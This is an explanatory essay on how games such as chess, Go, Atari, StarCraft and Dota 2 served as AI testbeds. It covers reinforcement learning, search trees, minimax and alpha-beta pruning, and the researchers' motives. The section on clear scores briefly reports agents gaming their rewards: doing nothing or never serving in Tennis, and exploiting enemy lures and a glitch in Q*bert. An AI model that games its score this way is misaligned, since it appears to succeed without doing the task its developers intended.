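# Games as a testbed for AI research: how Atari, Go and Dota 2 shaped the field

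## What a game testbed is, and the ideas needed to follow the history

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have used games to develop and test their programs since the field began. In 1949, Claude Shannon described how a computer might play chess. In 1952, Alan Turing worked through a chess program by hand because the computer available to him could not run it. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s was among the first programs that improved by learning. Later researchers turned to backgammon, Go, poker, Atari video games, StarCraft and Dota 2. Cohn calls this interest in games a fascination in *On evaluating artificial intelligence systems*, a chapter for the OECD.

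Games were an odd choice for a field that wanted general intelligence. Many of the people at the 1956 Dartmouth College workshop that founded AI research expected human-level machine intelligence within twenty years, according to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on game-playing programs. But a program that plays superb chess can usually do nothing else. Why did the field spend so much effort on games, and what followed from it?

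### Testbed, benchmark and milestone match

A testbed is an environment in which researchers develop and try out methods. A benchmark adds a fixed set of tasks and an agreed scoring rule, so research groups can compare their systems. A milestone match is a public contest between a program and leading human players, and people take the result as a sign of progress.

StarCraft, a series of science-fiction war games, has served as all three. Each player gathers resources, builds an army and sees only part of the map. Researchers used it as a testbed for planning and learning methods on a problem with hidden information, meaning facts about the state of the game that a player cannot see. Much of the work on a testbed is engineering. For example, *Multi-platform Version of StarCraft* (2018) describes how to package the 1998 game, Brood War, in a software container so that researchers can run it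 on different kinds of computer.

Tournaments turned StarCraft into a benchmark. Two academic conferences started annual competitions in 2010 and 2011, in which programs play each other under common rules. A tournament ranks the programs only against each other, so *A Survey of Real-Time Strategy Game AI Research and Competition in StarCraft*, by Ontañón, Synnaeve and colleagues, reports their grades on an online ladder with human players. The best programs were graded between D and D+, average amateurs between C+ and B, and professionals between A− and A+.

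The milestone match came with the sequel, StarCraft II. In January 2019 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, unveiled AlphaStar, a program that had beaten two professionals, TLO and MaNa, in private. It then lost a live match to MaNa. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), a paper on whether such contests are fair, had to change before publication because its first draft described humans as clearly ahead.

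Success in one of these roles is little evidence of success in the others. Brood War was a useful testbed for years even though programs played it poorly. A laboratory can also win a famous match with a system that no other group can run.

### Learning to play on a three-by-three board

Many of the later systems in this history used at least some reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error to choose actions that bring more reward over time. Noughts and crosses is a small enough game to illustrate every part of this process.

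The agent is the program that observes the board and chooses where to place each cross. The reward is the number that training is meant to increase, say 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. The agent receives it only when the game ends and isn't told which of its moves contributed to the result. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in a situation. On the empty board, an untrained policy might give each of the nine squares a probability of 1/9. A value function estimates how much future reward to expect from a position, which here is roughly the chance of winning, with a draw counting as half a win.

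The simplest value function is a table with one entry for each position. Finished games get their true reward and everything else starts at 0.5, which is just a guess. The agent then plays a great many games. It usually moves to the position with the highest entry and now and then tries something else, because otherwise it would never find out about moves that it had wrongly marked down. After each move it shifts the entry for the earlier position $s$ a little way toward the entry for the later position $s'$:

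$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[V(s') - V(s)]$$

The step size $\alpha$ is a small number such as 0.1. If the agent completes a row from a position whose entry is 0.5, that entry rises to 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.55. When the agent passes through the position one move earlier in a later game, that position's entry rises from 0.5 to 0.505. Over thousands of games, these small changes spread back to the opening positions, and the agent's first moves come to depend on results several moves away.

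A table is enough here because noughts and crosses has only 5,478 legal positions, by Plaat's count. Go has about $10^{170}$. For games of that size, researchers replace the table with a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. It takes the board as input (nine numbers for noughts and crosses) and returns a value, a probability for each move, or both. Training changes the weights so that the outputs move in the direction given by the formula. The network uses the same weights for every position, so it also returns estimates for positions that never came up in training, though these may be bad.

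The agent also needs an opponent. In self-play, the opponent is a current or earlier copy of the agent, so it gets stronger as the agent does, and no human opponent is needed. TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, started with random weights, so its first moves were random. It reached the level of an intermediate human player through self-play alone, and world class with the addition of a simple search. However, an agent trained this way only learns to answer the strategies its copies use. Risi and Preuss (2020), in *From Chess and Atari to StarCraft and Beyond*, point out that self-play was not enough for StarCraft, where human opponents may play in very different ways.

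All of this vocabulary is also used outside games. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) uses the same symbols for states, actions, rewards and policies in chapters on drones, communication networks and language models that reason.

### The search tree and its size

Besides learning, the other main idea in this history is looking ahead. An empty noughts-and-crosses board allows nine possible first moves, eight replies to each of them, seven answers to each reply, and so on. This branching set of moves and replies is called the search tree. It would contain 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 lines of play if every game continued until the board was full, but the actual number is lower because some games end early. A computer can go through them all and work backwards from the results to find the best move in every position, a procedure called minimax.

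In bigger games the number of choices varies from move to move, so researchers use an average. With $b$ choices per move over $d$ moves, counting each player's turn as one move, the tree has about $b^d$ lines of play. The usual figures are 35 choices over 80 moves for chess and 250 choices over 150 moves for Go:

- Chess: $35^{80}$. Since $\log_{10} 35 \approx 1.544$, the exponent is 80 × 1.544 ≈ 123.5, so the tree has more than $10^{123}$ lines.
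- Go: $250^{150}$. Since $\log_{10} 250 \approx 2.398$, the exponent is 150 × 2.398 ≈ 359.7, so the tree has nearly $10^{360}$ lines.

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, evaluated 200 million positions a second. At that speed, searching the whole chess tree would take more than $10^{107}$ years.

These figures count lines of play. The number of distinct positions is far smaller, about $10^{47}$ for chess, because different orders of moves can lead to the same position. John Tromp published the exact number of legal Go positions in 2016, but the number of lines of play is estimated from rough averages. Ontañón and colleagues estimate that Go has 30 to 300 choices per move over 150 to 200 moves, which gives anywhere from $10^{222}$ to $10^{495}$ lines of play.

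A program can avoid searching most of the tree in two ways. It can stop after a few moves and use a value function to estimate how good the position is. Looking six moves ahead in chess gives $35^6$ lines, about 1.8 billion, which would take nine seconds to search at Deep Blue's speed. It can also use a policy to pick out the likely moves and ignore the rest. This doesn't help much alone, because keeping five moves out of 35 at every turn still leaves about $10^{56}$ lines over a full game. Doing both leaves $5^6$, or 15,625 lines. Engineers and chess masters built most of Deep Blue's judgements about positions and moves by hand, while those of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, came from trained networks, and this is a large part of the difference between the two programs.

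The same calculation works badly for a real-time video game, because the result depends more on the assumptions than on the game. Ontañón and colleagues assumed that a StarCraft player controls 50 to 200 units with about ten sensible actions each, which gives between $10^{50}$ and $10^{200}$ choices at every step. A 25-minute game at 24 frames a second has 36,000 steps, so the low end gives a tree with $10^{1{,}800{,}000}$ lines of play. *Forward Modeling for Partial Observation Strategy Games* (2018) assumes 50 units, 25 actions each and a 15-minute game, which gives about $10^{1{,}510{,}000}$. Both sets of assumptions are reasonable, but the results differ by a factor of roughly $10^{290{,}000}$.

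A deeper problem is that StarCraft does not fit a tree of alternating moves. Players act at the same time, their orders take time to carry out, and some actions succeed only by chance. The game advances every 42 milliseconds, whether or not a program has finished calculating. The worst problem for search is that a player who cannot see the enemy base does not know which position the tree should start from, and would have to consider every army the opponent might have built. Ontañón and colleagues concluded that programmers could not use ordinary tree search on such games without simplifying the games first, and they judged humans "vastly superior" to computers at the time. But *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey* (2020) lists StarCraft, Dota and Capture the Flag as games in which programs had matched or exceeded human performance.

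### The main games and systems

The games researchers took up differed in more than size. No-limit poker has fewer states than Go by the usual estimates, but because players hide their cards, programs didn't beat its best players until a year after they beat Go's. The table lists the main steps, and Plaat's history covers most of those before 2019.

| Date | Game | System | What was new about the game | Result |
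|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Checkers | Samuel's program | Simple enough for an early computer | Improved by learning; amateur level by about 1970 |
| 1992 | Backgammon | TD-Gammon | Dice | World-class play, learned largely through self-play |
| 1994 | Checkers | Chinook | The same game, now at world-title level | Won the man–machine title; its makers proved in 2007 that perfect play is a draw |
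| 1997 | Chess | Deep Blue | About 35 choices per move and sudden tactical swings | Beat Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ |
| 1997 | Othello | Logistello | Counting pieces is a poor guide to who is ahead | Beat world champion Takeshi Murakami 6–0 |
| 2013–15 | Atari video games | DQN | Dozens of games for one method, with screen pixels as input | Human level or better on many of them |
| 2016 | Go | AlphaGo | About 250 choices per move and no good hand-written value function | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
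| 2017 | Go, chess and shogi | AlphaZero | Three board games for one method | Learned all three from self-play alone |
| 2017 | Two-player no-limit poker | Libratus | Hidden cards and bets of almost any size | Beat leading professionals |
| 2019 | Dota 2 | OpenAI Five | Teams of five in long real-time games | Beat the reigning world champions |
| 2019 | StarCraft II | AlphaStar | Large armies and an economy to run, in real time | Beat two professionals in private, then lost a live match to one of them |
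| 2022 | Diplomacy | Cicero | Negotiation with people in ordinary language | Ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league |
| 2025–26 | Pokémon, chess and others | General-purpose models such as Gemini | The game is one the model was not built to play | Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in 2025; tests on other games continued in 2026 |

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Dates and results alone cannot explain why researchers picked these games or how the choice affected their work. Their papers give reasons, but some of those papers were sales pitches. Risi and Preuss, who work in the field, say that its early proponents wrote "advertisement articles" to justify it. A historian can check the stated reasons against what researchers did later, and chess has a long enough record for that.

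Experiments that many groups run on the same games are better evidence about methods than public matches are. Cohen and Howe (1988), in *How Evaluation Guides AI Research*, wanted evaluation to show researchers how and why their own programs work, and to help others understand the available methods and build on them. Shared experiments can do some of this. A public match does much less, because a handful of games only establishes that one program beat certain players under certain conditions. A match's larger effect may be on students, funders and company executives, and could be measured in counts of papers, computing power and money. But a rise in these after a famous match could have had another cause, such as the spread of deep learning through the rest of AI in the same years.

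The hardest of these questions is whether work on games was useful elsewhere. The most direct evidence is a method that researchers developed on a game and then used for something else, which is one form of what the field calls transfer. A documented case of transfer is strong evidence that games contributed something, but researchers might have found the same method, perhaps sooner, by working on another problem. Tests of general-purpose models on unfamiliar games instead show how far skill at one task goes along with skill at others.

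## The reasons researchers gave for choosing games

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories gave four reasons for choosing chess. Its moves and goal are sharply defined. It is neither trivial nor too difficult for a satisfactory solution. People generally believe that it takes thought, so a machine that played well would force them either to accept that thinking can be mechanized or to narrow what they mean by "thinking". Its separate squares and pieces also suit a digital computer.

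Shannon called the problem of programming a computer to play chess "perhaps of no practical importance", but he hoped that solving it would act as a "wedge" in attacking more significant problems. He named eight, including routing telephone calls, translating languages, making simplified military decisions and orchestrating a melody. He thought these resembled chess because they involve things other than numbers, require judgement and trial and error, and have answers that range from good to bad.

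Fifty years later, John Laird and Michael van Lent of the University of Michigan rejected chess and Go because such games emphasize "only a few human capabilities such as search and decision making". Their group had spent most of the 1990s building simulated pilots for military training, but the military simulators took so much time and money to use that few other researchers could join in. In *Human-level AI's Killer Application* (2000) and a 2001 magazine article of the same name, they proposed using commercial video games such as Quake and StarCraft instead. They also expected that game companies would soon need characters with human-level AI and would compete on them as they had on graphics. According to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Electric Dreams, Part 1*, this expectation "didn't quite work out".

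At a conference in 2003, Michael Buro of the University of Alberta argued for using real-time strategy video games in AI research. *RTS Games and Real–Time AI Research*, a longer version of the argument by Buro and Furtak, lists the research problems these games contain, such as planning against an opponent in real time, acting on incomplete information and learning an opponent's weaknesses within a few games. In one example from Warcraft II, trees seal off every player's starting corner, and a gold mine lies in the middle of the map. A human player cut through the trees right away to claim the mine. The computer player started chopping only after it had run out of gold, and it lost.

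Later authors argued for games in general. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) lists eleven arguments, including games' simple rules and the fun of playing them. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues chose Atari games for *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) because they wanted test problems that were varied, interesting and independently made. Togelius described *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* (2016), which he wrote for a broad audience, as "equal parts propaganda and science fiction".

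DeepMind and OpenAI, the laboratories behind the best-known matches, gave similar reasons for choosing games. Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, told VentureBeat in 2018 that games were "a very convenient proving ground" for algorithms meant for real problems. OpenAI (2018) wrote that complex video games capture more of the real world's "messiness" and continuous nature than chess or Go do. By August 2026 DeepMind's emphasis had changed. Moufarek and Bolton (2026), in *From Atari to EVE Online*, point out that the real world has no scores or rule books, and they now value games for studying memory, continual learning and plans that last for months.

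### The argument in five premises

Together these authors make roughly one argument, though none of them sets it out in quite this form:

1. Games are cheap, fast and safe to simulate.
2. They give a clear score.
3. They come in graded difficulty, with human players for comparison.
4. Other people designed them, so they were not made to suit an algorithm.
5. Playing them well takes abilities that are useful elsewhere.

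Premises 1 to 4 are about whether games are convenient and fair to experiment on. Progress on games matters to the rest of AI only if premise 5 is true as well.

### Cost, speed and safety

When Togelius began his PhD, he planned to evolve software for robots that would learn from their mistakes. Each robot had to attempt a task thousands of times, at perhaps a few minutes an attempt, so even a simple experiment would take several days. The robot usually broke down as well, so he switched to video games.

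Atari games show how much time a simulation can save. The software that Bellemare and colleagues released runs them at up to 6,000 frames a second, while a person plays at 60. In one of their learning trials, an agent played 5,500 games of up to five minutes each. This would take up to 19 days at normal speed, but only up to about four and a half hours at full speed, plus the agent's computing time.

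Dota 2 was a much worse fit, because it was neither cheap nor fast to run. A chess engine applies the rules of the game in nanoseconds, but Dota 2's rules fill hundreds of thousands of lines of code and take milliseconds to run at each step, about a million times longer. OpenAI made up for this with 128,000 processor cores, which together played 180 years' worth of games a day. It also gave its agent the state of the game as a list of numbers, because drawing the screen would have taken thousands of graphics processors. Still, anyone with enough computers can run thousands of copies of Dota 2 at once, which is impossible with a single robot.

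Safety is the least controversial reason for choosing games. A bad move in a simulated game harms nobody. DeepMind is starting its work on EVE Online, a space game, with an offline copy away from live players.

### A clear score

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief technology officer, said in the Y Combinator podcast interview *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017) that success at a game is "very binary testable". Togelius made the same point in Quartz's *Why are AI researchers so obsessed with games?*, saying with a laugh that "the real world doesn't have interesting tasks", whereas games have their rewards "right there".

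An agent can earn a good score without playing well. In Atari's Tennis, the best policy Bellemare and colleagues found among their learning agents and simple baselines was to do nothing, which avoided losing points. An agent could also make the game last forever by never serving, so the software can cut a game off after a set number of frames. Quartz reported that an agent at the University of Freiburg learned to play Q*bert by repeatedly luring enemies off the edge of the stage for points and extra lives. It also found a glitch worth hundreds of thousands of points.

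Games give a clear measure of success, but in a long game the final result may be of little help in training. OpenAI's Dota 2 agent made about 20,000 moves before a match produced a winner. OpenAI therefore designed most of the agent's reward itself, basing it on things that human players track during a match, such as wealth, kills and deaths. An earlier one-on-one bot trained only on wins and losses learned about ten times more slowly and reached a skill rating of 70, compared with 90 for the best bot.

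### Graded difficulty and human opponents

People learn most games by playing them, so even a poor player can make some progress and a good one can still improve. Schaul and colleagues thought this gradual progress ideal for reinforcement learning. Games also come with human opponents at many levels of skill. In May 2018 a version of OpenAI Five won one of two games against the best team of OpenAI employees, who ranked around the 46th percentile of Dota 2 players. The June version beat that team and two others. It then won two of its first three games against an amateur team at the 93rd percentile, and two of its first three against a semi-professional team at the 99th.

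An increase in difficulty that is gradual for people can be abrupt for a program. Bellemare and colleagues wrote that Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari exploration game, seemed to need high-level planning far beyond their methods. In Tennis, a player can't score until they have managed a fairly elaborate sequence of actions. An agent that starts with random moves may never get that far, and then it has no success to learn from.

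The comparison with people also depends on who plays. Bellemare and colleagues tested one person who had never played an Atari game and averaged their scores over five attempts at each of a few games. In Seaquest, a submarine game, this person scored 156. A simple program that repeated one joystick action 95% of the time and otherwise acted at random scored 451. The researchers said they weren't offering an accurate human standard. Without that warning, a reader could mistake the program's score for superhuman performance.

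### Games that other people designed

Researchers who write both a program and its test may unintentionally make the test too easy for the program. Bellemare and colleagues could avoid this kind of bias by using Atari games, which commercial designers had made to entertain people. Schaul and colleagues similarly valued game competitions because everyone works on a problem that nobody designed to favour a particular algorithm.

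One danger of using games is that researchers fit the algorithm to the game. Togelius, who helped to run several game AI competitions, saw this happen in car racing. In the first years, the leading entries used simulated evolution to train a neural network to keep the car on the track. Later, most of the best entries used simple hand-written rules to steer, and used learning only to memorize the shape of the track. The cars got better with each lap, but Togelius thought researchers could learn very little about intelligence in general from the change.

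Tests on unfamiliar games reduce this problem. Bellemare and colleagues adjusted their methods on five games and then tested them on fifty others. One method, which tried to pick out objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the first five and much worse on the rest. But every Atari game is public, so a researcher can still tune a system to all of them. Togelius and colleagues therefore set up a competition in which programs play ten games that only the organizers have seen.

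Researchers also alter the games they use. In 2018 OpenAI Five played with a limited set of characters, and OpenAI acknowledged that this made the game very different from Dota 2 at the top professional level. Buro went further. Because game companies were reluctant to add interfaces for AI programs, he started a project in 2001 to build a free real-time strategy game whose rules researchers could rewrite. This solved the problem of access, but it also meant that AI researchers were once again designing their own test.

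### Abilities useful elsewhere

Most of these researchers expressed only a hope that work on games would help solve real problems. Shannon used the word "hope", as did OpenAI, which wanted systems able to solve complex video games to be "highly general, with applications outside of games". Moufarek and Bolton write of tasks that "may one day transfer" to real problems. Buro and Furtak were more confident. They saw a good chance of a strong autonomous command-and-control system within a couple of years, and expected their research to have considerable impact on real-time control. A decade later, the best StarCraft programs still played worse than average amateurs.

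The other four premises give no support to this one, even if they are all true. The old game of Nim shows why. Players take turns removing matches from piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. Nim is quick to simulate, has a clear winner, gets harder for people as the piles grow, and was not invented by AI researchers. It also has a complete solution, which Shannon describes. Write the size of each pile in binary, one number under another, and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move will lose against perfect play, and otherwise that player can win.

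Suppose the piles hold 3, 4 and 5 matches. In binary these are 011, 100 and 101. The left and right columns each contain two ones, but the middle column contains only one, so the player to move can win by taking two matches from the pile of three. This leaves 001, 100 and 101, with an even number of ones in every column. A machine that played Nim perfectly already existed when Shannon wrote, but its method doesn't help with translating a language or routing a telephone call.

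Difficulty alone doesn't prove that a game requires useful abilities, although perhaps a hard enough game does, since chess is richer than Nim and Go is richer still. Schaul and colleagues, who were arguing in favour of games, recalled the old promise that serious progress on chess would produce insights and techniques for real-world problems, and judged that the answer was "well, no". They concluded that researchers should test programs on a broad selection of unfamiliar games.

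### The objection from the physical world

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that researchers should study intelligence in the physical world, using machines that sense their surroundings and act in them. Laird and van Lent saw it as an advantage that video games let researchers "finesse many of the pesky issues" of real sensors and motors. If Brooks is right, researchers who avoid those issues leave out a large part of what intelligence is for.

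Schaul and colleagues conceded that board games leave out the body, but argued that a test could include games set in three-dimensional worlds, where an agent would have to interpret images and work out how its movements relate to the space around it. DeepMind has since moved in this direction with SIMA, an agent that sees the screen as a player would and uses a keyboard and mouse.

This is only a partial answer, because a virtual body obeys whatever physics its programmers wrote. Togelius complained that real robots spoil experiments by behaving differently as their batteries run down and their motors warm up, but someone who agrees with Brooks would see coping with those changes as part of the problem AI has to solve.

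The better reply is that training robots is impractical. Togelius accepted that robotics had improved the understanding of intelligence and contributed to self-driving cars, but he complained that robots which learn by trial and error were too slow, fragile and expensive for anyone to get from simple skills to complex ones. A researcher can accept everything Brooks wrote about the importance of the physical world and still decide to begin in a simulation. It remains unclear how much of the work will carry over to the physical world, and the convenience of games has no bearing on that.

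### The objection from what is hard for people

Richard Socher, a former chief scientist at Salesforce, told VentureBeat that people often believe "things that are hard for humans are hard for computers". He compared excitement about game-playing systems to excitement about a computer that can multiply very large numbers. He said that after AI mastered chess, it was good at chess but no smarter than people.

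The best example comes from Noam Brown, then a researcher at Meta, in the same article. Brown says bots have beaten human players at Counter-Strike, a team shooting game, since the 1990s, because fast reflexes and accurate aim are enough to do well. They have done so even though the game involves cooperation, long-term planning and hidden information, which would seem to make it very difficult for a program. This is a serious problem for the lists of abilities in papers about games, because such a list describes what people use to play a game well, and a program may win with something else. OpenAI justified Dota 2 partly by its long matches and hidden information, which Counter-Strike also has.

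One reply is to choose games at which people still beat machines. Buro and Churchill (2012), in *Real-Time Strategy Game Competitions*, agreed that complexity alone was "not a convincing motivation" for studying strategy games. They were attracted to these games because people outplayed programs by reasoning about space and time and by planning far ahead. Brown's own test is similar, in that a good benchmark must require techniques that are harder for machines than for humans, such as communication and fast adaptation. This is a sensible way to pick a game, but if a program eventually wins through speed or an enormous amount of practice, the researchers may learn little about the ability that interested them.

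Another reply is to test agents on many games. A trick that wins one game helps little in a test on dozens of unfamiliar ones, which is why Schaul and colleagues wanted such a test. They argued that an agent able to play both Go and poker at a high level would be more generally intelligent than anything that existed in 2011. Socher's objection is much weaker against such a test than against a single famous match. He also allowed that games had given researchers some interesting new ideas, so he was mainly criticizing the trained systems. Togelius made the same distinction when he told Quartz that methods invented for games had transferred to the real world, while systems trained on games mostly had not.

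### Popularity, publicity and access

The five premises are reasons to use games, but they don't explain why a laboratory picked one particular game. According to Brockman, OpenAI knew that it wanted a hard game but not which one, so in late 2016 the team worked down the list of the most popular games on Twitch, a website where people watch others play. League of Legends was at the top, but it didn't run on Linux, the operating system OpenAI needed, and had no interface through which a program could play. Dota 2 was the first game on the list with everything the team wanted. It ran on Linux, had an interface for people who modify the game, and had a community that analysed recorded matches. Synced (2018) reports that the researchers also surveyed Steam, an online game store.

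Dota 2's publisher, Valve, helped by being open to people who tinker with its games. In December 2016 it released an interface specifically for bots, which Brockman called a total coincidence. Fifteen years earlier, Buro had built his own game because he lacked such a publisher.

OpenAI's published research reasons for wanting a complex video game apply almost equally well to League of Legends, which is also a long team game with hidden information. OpenAI chose Dota 2 in particular because of its popularity and software access.

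Researchers also valued the publicity that popular games bring. Schaul and colleagues listed fun, public awareness and industry money among their eleven arguments for using games. They wrote that research on games makes it easier to find students and to explain a breakthrough to the public. They also thought that funding could be easier to get, although a decade earlier Laird and van Lent had named research funding as the one thing the field lacked. In *Millions of dollars are being spent to create superhuman video gamers*, Cowling gives a company's reason for choosing competitive video games, which is that they offer an easy measure of performance that also attracts substantial public interest.

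Mike Cook, an AI researcher and game designer, told VentureBeat that a game chosen as a target for AI has to be known to people who don't play games and has to feel meaningful to beat. Chess and Go easily met both conditions because of their place in the wider culture. A shooting game might not, since people already expect computers to have fast reactions.

OpenAI's final Dota 2 match in April 2019 had both a promotional and a scientific purpose, according to *Why Video Games Are Key to Better A.I.* (Vanian, 2019). OpenAI had recently set up a company to make fundraising easier, and Brockman said that it would need to raise billions of dollars. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, called the pursuit of such milestones a matter of public relations and said that researchers would be doing something else if the public weren't interested.

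Personal history was another factor at DeepMind. Hassabis had been a game developer before he helped to found the company, and Moufarek and Bolton write that many of their colleagues had been too. People with this background know which games are interesting and how to work with the studios that make them. It very likely had some influence on what they chose to study, though they probably also needed the other reasons to persuade investors and fellow researchers.

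### What stated reasons can prove about motives

The reasons researchers published for choosing games are better evidence of what they thought would persuade readers than of what motivated them. Researchers who propose a new testbed need other people to adopt it, and companies use announcements partly as advertising, so both are likely to stress the reasons that sound most scientific.

Shannon had little to gain from writing that his problem might have no practical importance, which makes the statement more credible. There is a similar reason to believe Brockman's story about the Twitch list, which makes the choice sound less principled than OpenAI's announcement does, although he was recalling events from a year earlier. Moufarek and Bolton wrote in 2026 that games had led to progress on protein structure, but this success came after DeepMind had chosen Atari and Go, so it can't show what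 the founders expected when they made that choice.

Even if researchers' statements were completely honest, readers couldn't tell from them how much each reason mattered. Someone can sincerely want to study long-term planning and also want a large audience, and Dota 2 offered both. What laboratories did later helps somewhat, but it can fit more than one motive. OpenAI eventually told VentureBeat that it was relying less on games as benchmarks and turning to other areas, including language. A laboratory might do this because it mainly wanted publicity and now had something more impressive to show, or because it had learned what it wanted from games.

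## What the history of computer chess shows about choosing a game

Researchers have worked on chess since the beginning of AI, so its history lets us compare what they hoped to learn from a game with what they went on to do. In the mid-1960s the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod was using scarce computer time at a Moscow physics institute to play chess against a program from Stanford University. He defended himself by calling chess the drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly on which geneticists did much of their early work. Kronrod eventually lost his post because of the physicists' complaints, but the phrase caught on.

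### The comparison with the fruit fly

AI researchers who compared chess to drosophila mostly meant that it was a simple system on which they could work out ideas before moving on to harder ones. In *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, the historian Nathan Ensmenger (2011) takes the comparison further, drawing on the historian of biology Robert Kohler's point that the choice of a laboratory organism is never neutral.

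Biologists adopted the fruit fly partly because it was convenient. The AI pioneer John McCarthy (1989) wrote in *The Fruitfly on the Fly* that a generation takes two weeks to breed, thousands of flies fit in a bottle, and they are cheap to feed. But flies suited some questions better than others. Once most laboratories had them, research on heredity flourished and biologists neglected embryology.

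Ensmenger thinks that something similar happened in AI. Researchers chose chess partly for the culture that surrounded it, and one technique, minimax search, proved the best way to win chess tournaments. They then put their effort into faster and better minimax programs at the expense of methods that might have been useful elsewhere. Work on the fruit fly led to fundamental theory in genetics, but Ensmenger thinks chess led to very little in AI.

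This combines a claim about chess programs with a much bigger one about AI as a whole. The evidence for the first is considerably stronger, and it depends on how chess programs work.

### Shannon's Type A and Type B programs

The full tree of chess moves is far too large to search, so a program has to stop early and score the positions it has reached. Shannon suggested a simple evaluation function that gives 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, then subtracts half a point for each weak pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move. The program subtracts the opponent's total from its own. If one side has a rook where the other has a bishop, and has six more legal moves, its advantage is 5 − 3 + 0.6 = 2.6 points.

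Shannon described two ways to use such a function. A Type A program examines every line of play to a fixed depth. A Type B program examines only promising lines and follows each one until the position is quiet. Stopping sooner can be misleading, because halfway through an exchange of queens one side appears to be a queen ahead.

Shannon expected Type A programs to be slow and weak. Looking three moves ahead for each side would produce about a billion positions, which would take more than 16 minutes to evaluate at a millionth of a second each. In an experiment by Adriaan de Groot, a chess master considered just 44 positions before choosing a move. A Type B program would likewise be selective, giving priority to checks, captures and attacks. Shannon warned that it mustn't discard moves just because they look bad, since giving up a piece is sometimes the strongest move.

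Type B was closer to human thought, as Ensmenger says, but Shannon preferred it more for its efficiency. He ended his paper by advising programmers to fit the strategy to the machine, which should "make more use of brutal calculation than humans". Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two other founders of AI, valued chess in 1958 as a way to simulate how people think, so programs that won by calculation would be a bigger setback for them than for Shannon.

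### Minimax and alpha-beta on a small tree

Minimax works the same way with estimated scores as with the results of finished games. Suppose White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. The program scores the nine resulting positions, with higher scores better for White. The scores below are invented, but the right-hand column matches an example in Shannon's paper.

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Score if Black replies well |
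|---|---|---|
| A | +3, +1, +5 | +1 |
| B | −7, +2, +4 | −7 |
| C | +6, −6, 0 | −6 |

Black will choose the lowest number in each row, so White picks A, the row whose lowest number is highest. Move C offers the best single outcome, +6, but Black has no reason to allow it. In a deeper tree, the program starts from the last positions and works backwards, taking the lowest number wherever Black moves and the highest wherever White moves.

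Alpha-beta pruning gets the same answer by scoring only six of the nine positions. After scoring all of row A, the program has established that White can get at least +1. The first reply in row B gives −7, so B must be worse than A, and the program can skip the other two replies. In row C, the first reply gives +6 and the second −6, so the program skips only the last. The name comes from the two bounds the program keeps as it searches, alpha for the score White can already guarantee and beta for the score Black can.

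The saving depends on the order of the moves. If Black's best reply came last in every row, the program would have to score seven or eight positions, depending on the order of the other replies in row C. If it always came first, five would be enough. Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, gives Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore's formula for the smallest possible number of final positions, with $W$ choices per move and a depth of $D$ moves:

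$$W^{\lceil D/2 \rceil} + W^{\lfloor D/2 \rfloor} - 1$$

The brackets round half of $D$ up in the first term and down in the second. For the small tree, the formula gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. With 36 choices and a depth of ten, it gives about 121 million positions, compared with 3.7 quadrillion for plain minimax. Andrew Lea, writing for BCS, the British computing institute, describes this as a reduction from 36 choices per move to about six.

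Type B pruning is riskier because it may discard a winning move that looks weak. Marsland called such methods "error prone and dangerous". Alpha-beta skips only moves that cannot change the result, which gave Type A programs much of the speed Shannon had hoped to get from selection.

### Why minimax spread

Ensmenger writes that minimax prevailed in the late 1960s and early 1970s, when the program Chess 4.0 won the first American computer chess championships. Programmers then almost completely abandoned Type B.

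Minimax was easy to write. In 1976 Peter Jennings fitted a chess program, Microchess, into 1,024 bytes of memory, and a version for home computers sold more than 50,000 copies. A programmer could also change the evaluation function without breaking the rest of the program, and find out in a few games whether the change had helped. Both hobbyists and professors could make improvements this way.

Faster computers improved chess programs even when nobody had a new idea. Ensmenger writes that performance rose linearly with processing power, which is true of the number of positions examined but not of how far ahead a program can search. With about six effective choices per move, a computer has to be six times as fast to search one move further. Even so, computers improved so quickly that chess programs got better year after year. This steady progress was valuable to AI researchers, who had missed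 many of their predictions and lost funding after the Lighthill Report, a highly critical British review published in the 1970s.

Programmers never got rid of selection entirely, because searching to a fixed depth causes its own mistakes. Marsland gives an example in which Black is about to lose a queen to a bishop. Black can delay the loss by putting four pawns in the bishop's path, one after another, and losing each of them. A program searching eight moves ahead would treat the queen as saved, because its search stops before the queen is captured. Programmers reduced this problem, called the horizon effect, by extending the search through captures and other forcing moves, much as Shannon had recommended for Type B.

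According to Marsland, every chess program of the mid-1980s searched all moves near the start of the tree and only some of them deeper down. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon* describes today's programs as closer to Type A but with some features of Type B. Ensmenger is right that minimax won, but his account understates how much the winning approach mixed the two types.

### Notation, tournaments and prizes

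Checkers and Go also have clear rules and a clear winner, so the rules alone can't explain why researchers settled on chess. Ensmenger attributes the choice to work that chess players had already done. They had a standard notation, so programmers could easily give a computer centuries of games, openings and puzzles. They had worked out rough values for the pieces to teach beginners. They were also used to playing by post against opponents they never saw. Go was just as old and at least as deep, but few people outside Asia played it.

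Many early programmers were chess players themselves. Employers looked for people who played chess, and IBM's first programmers included a US Open champion.

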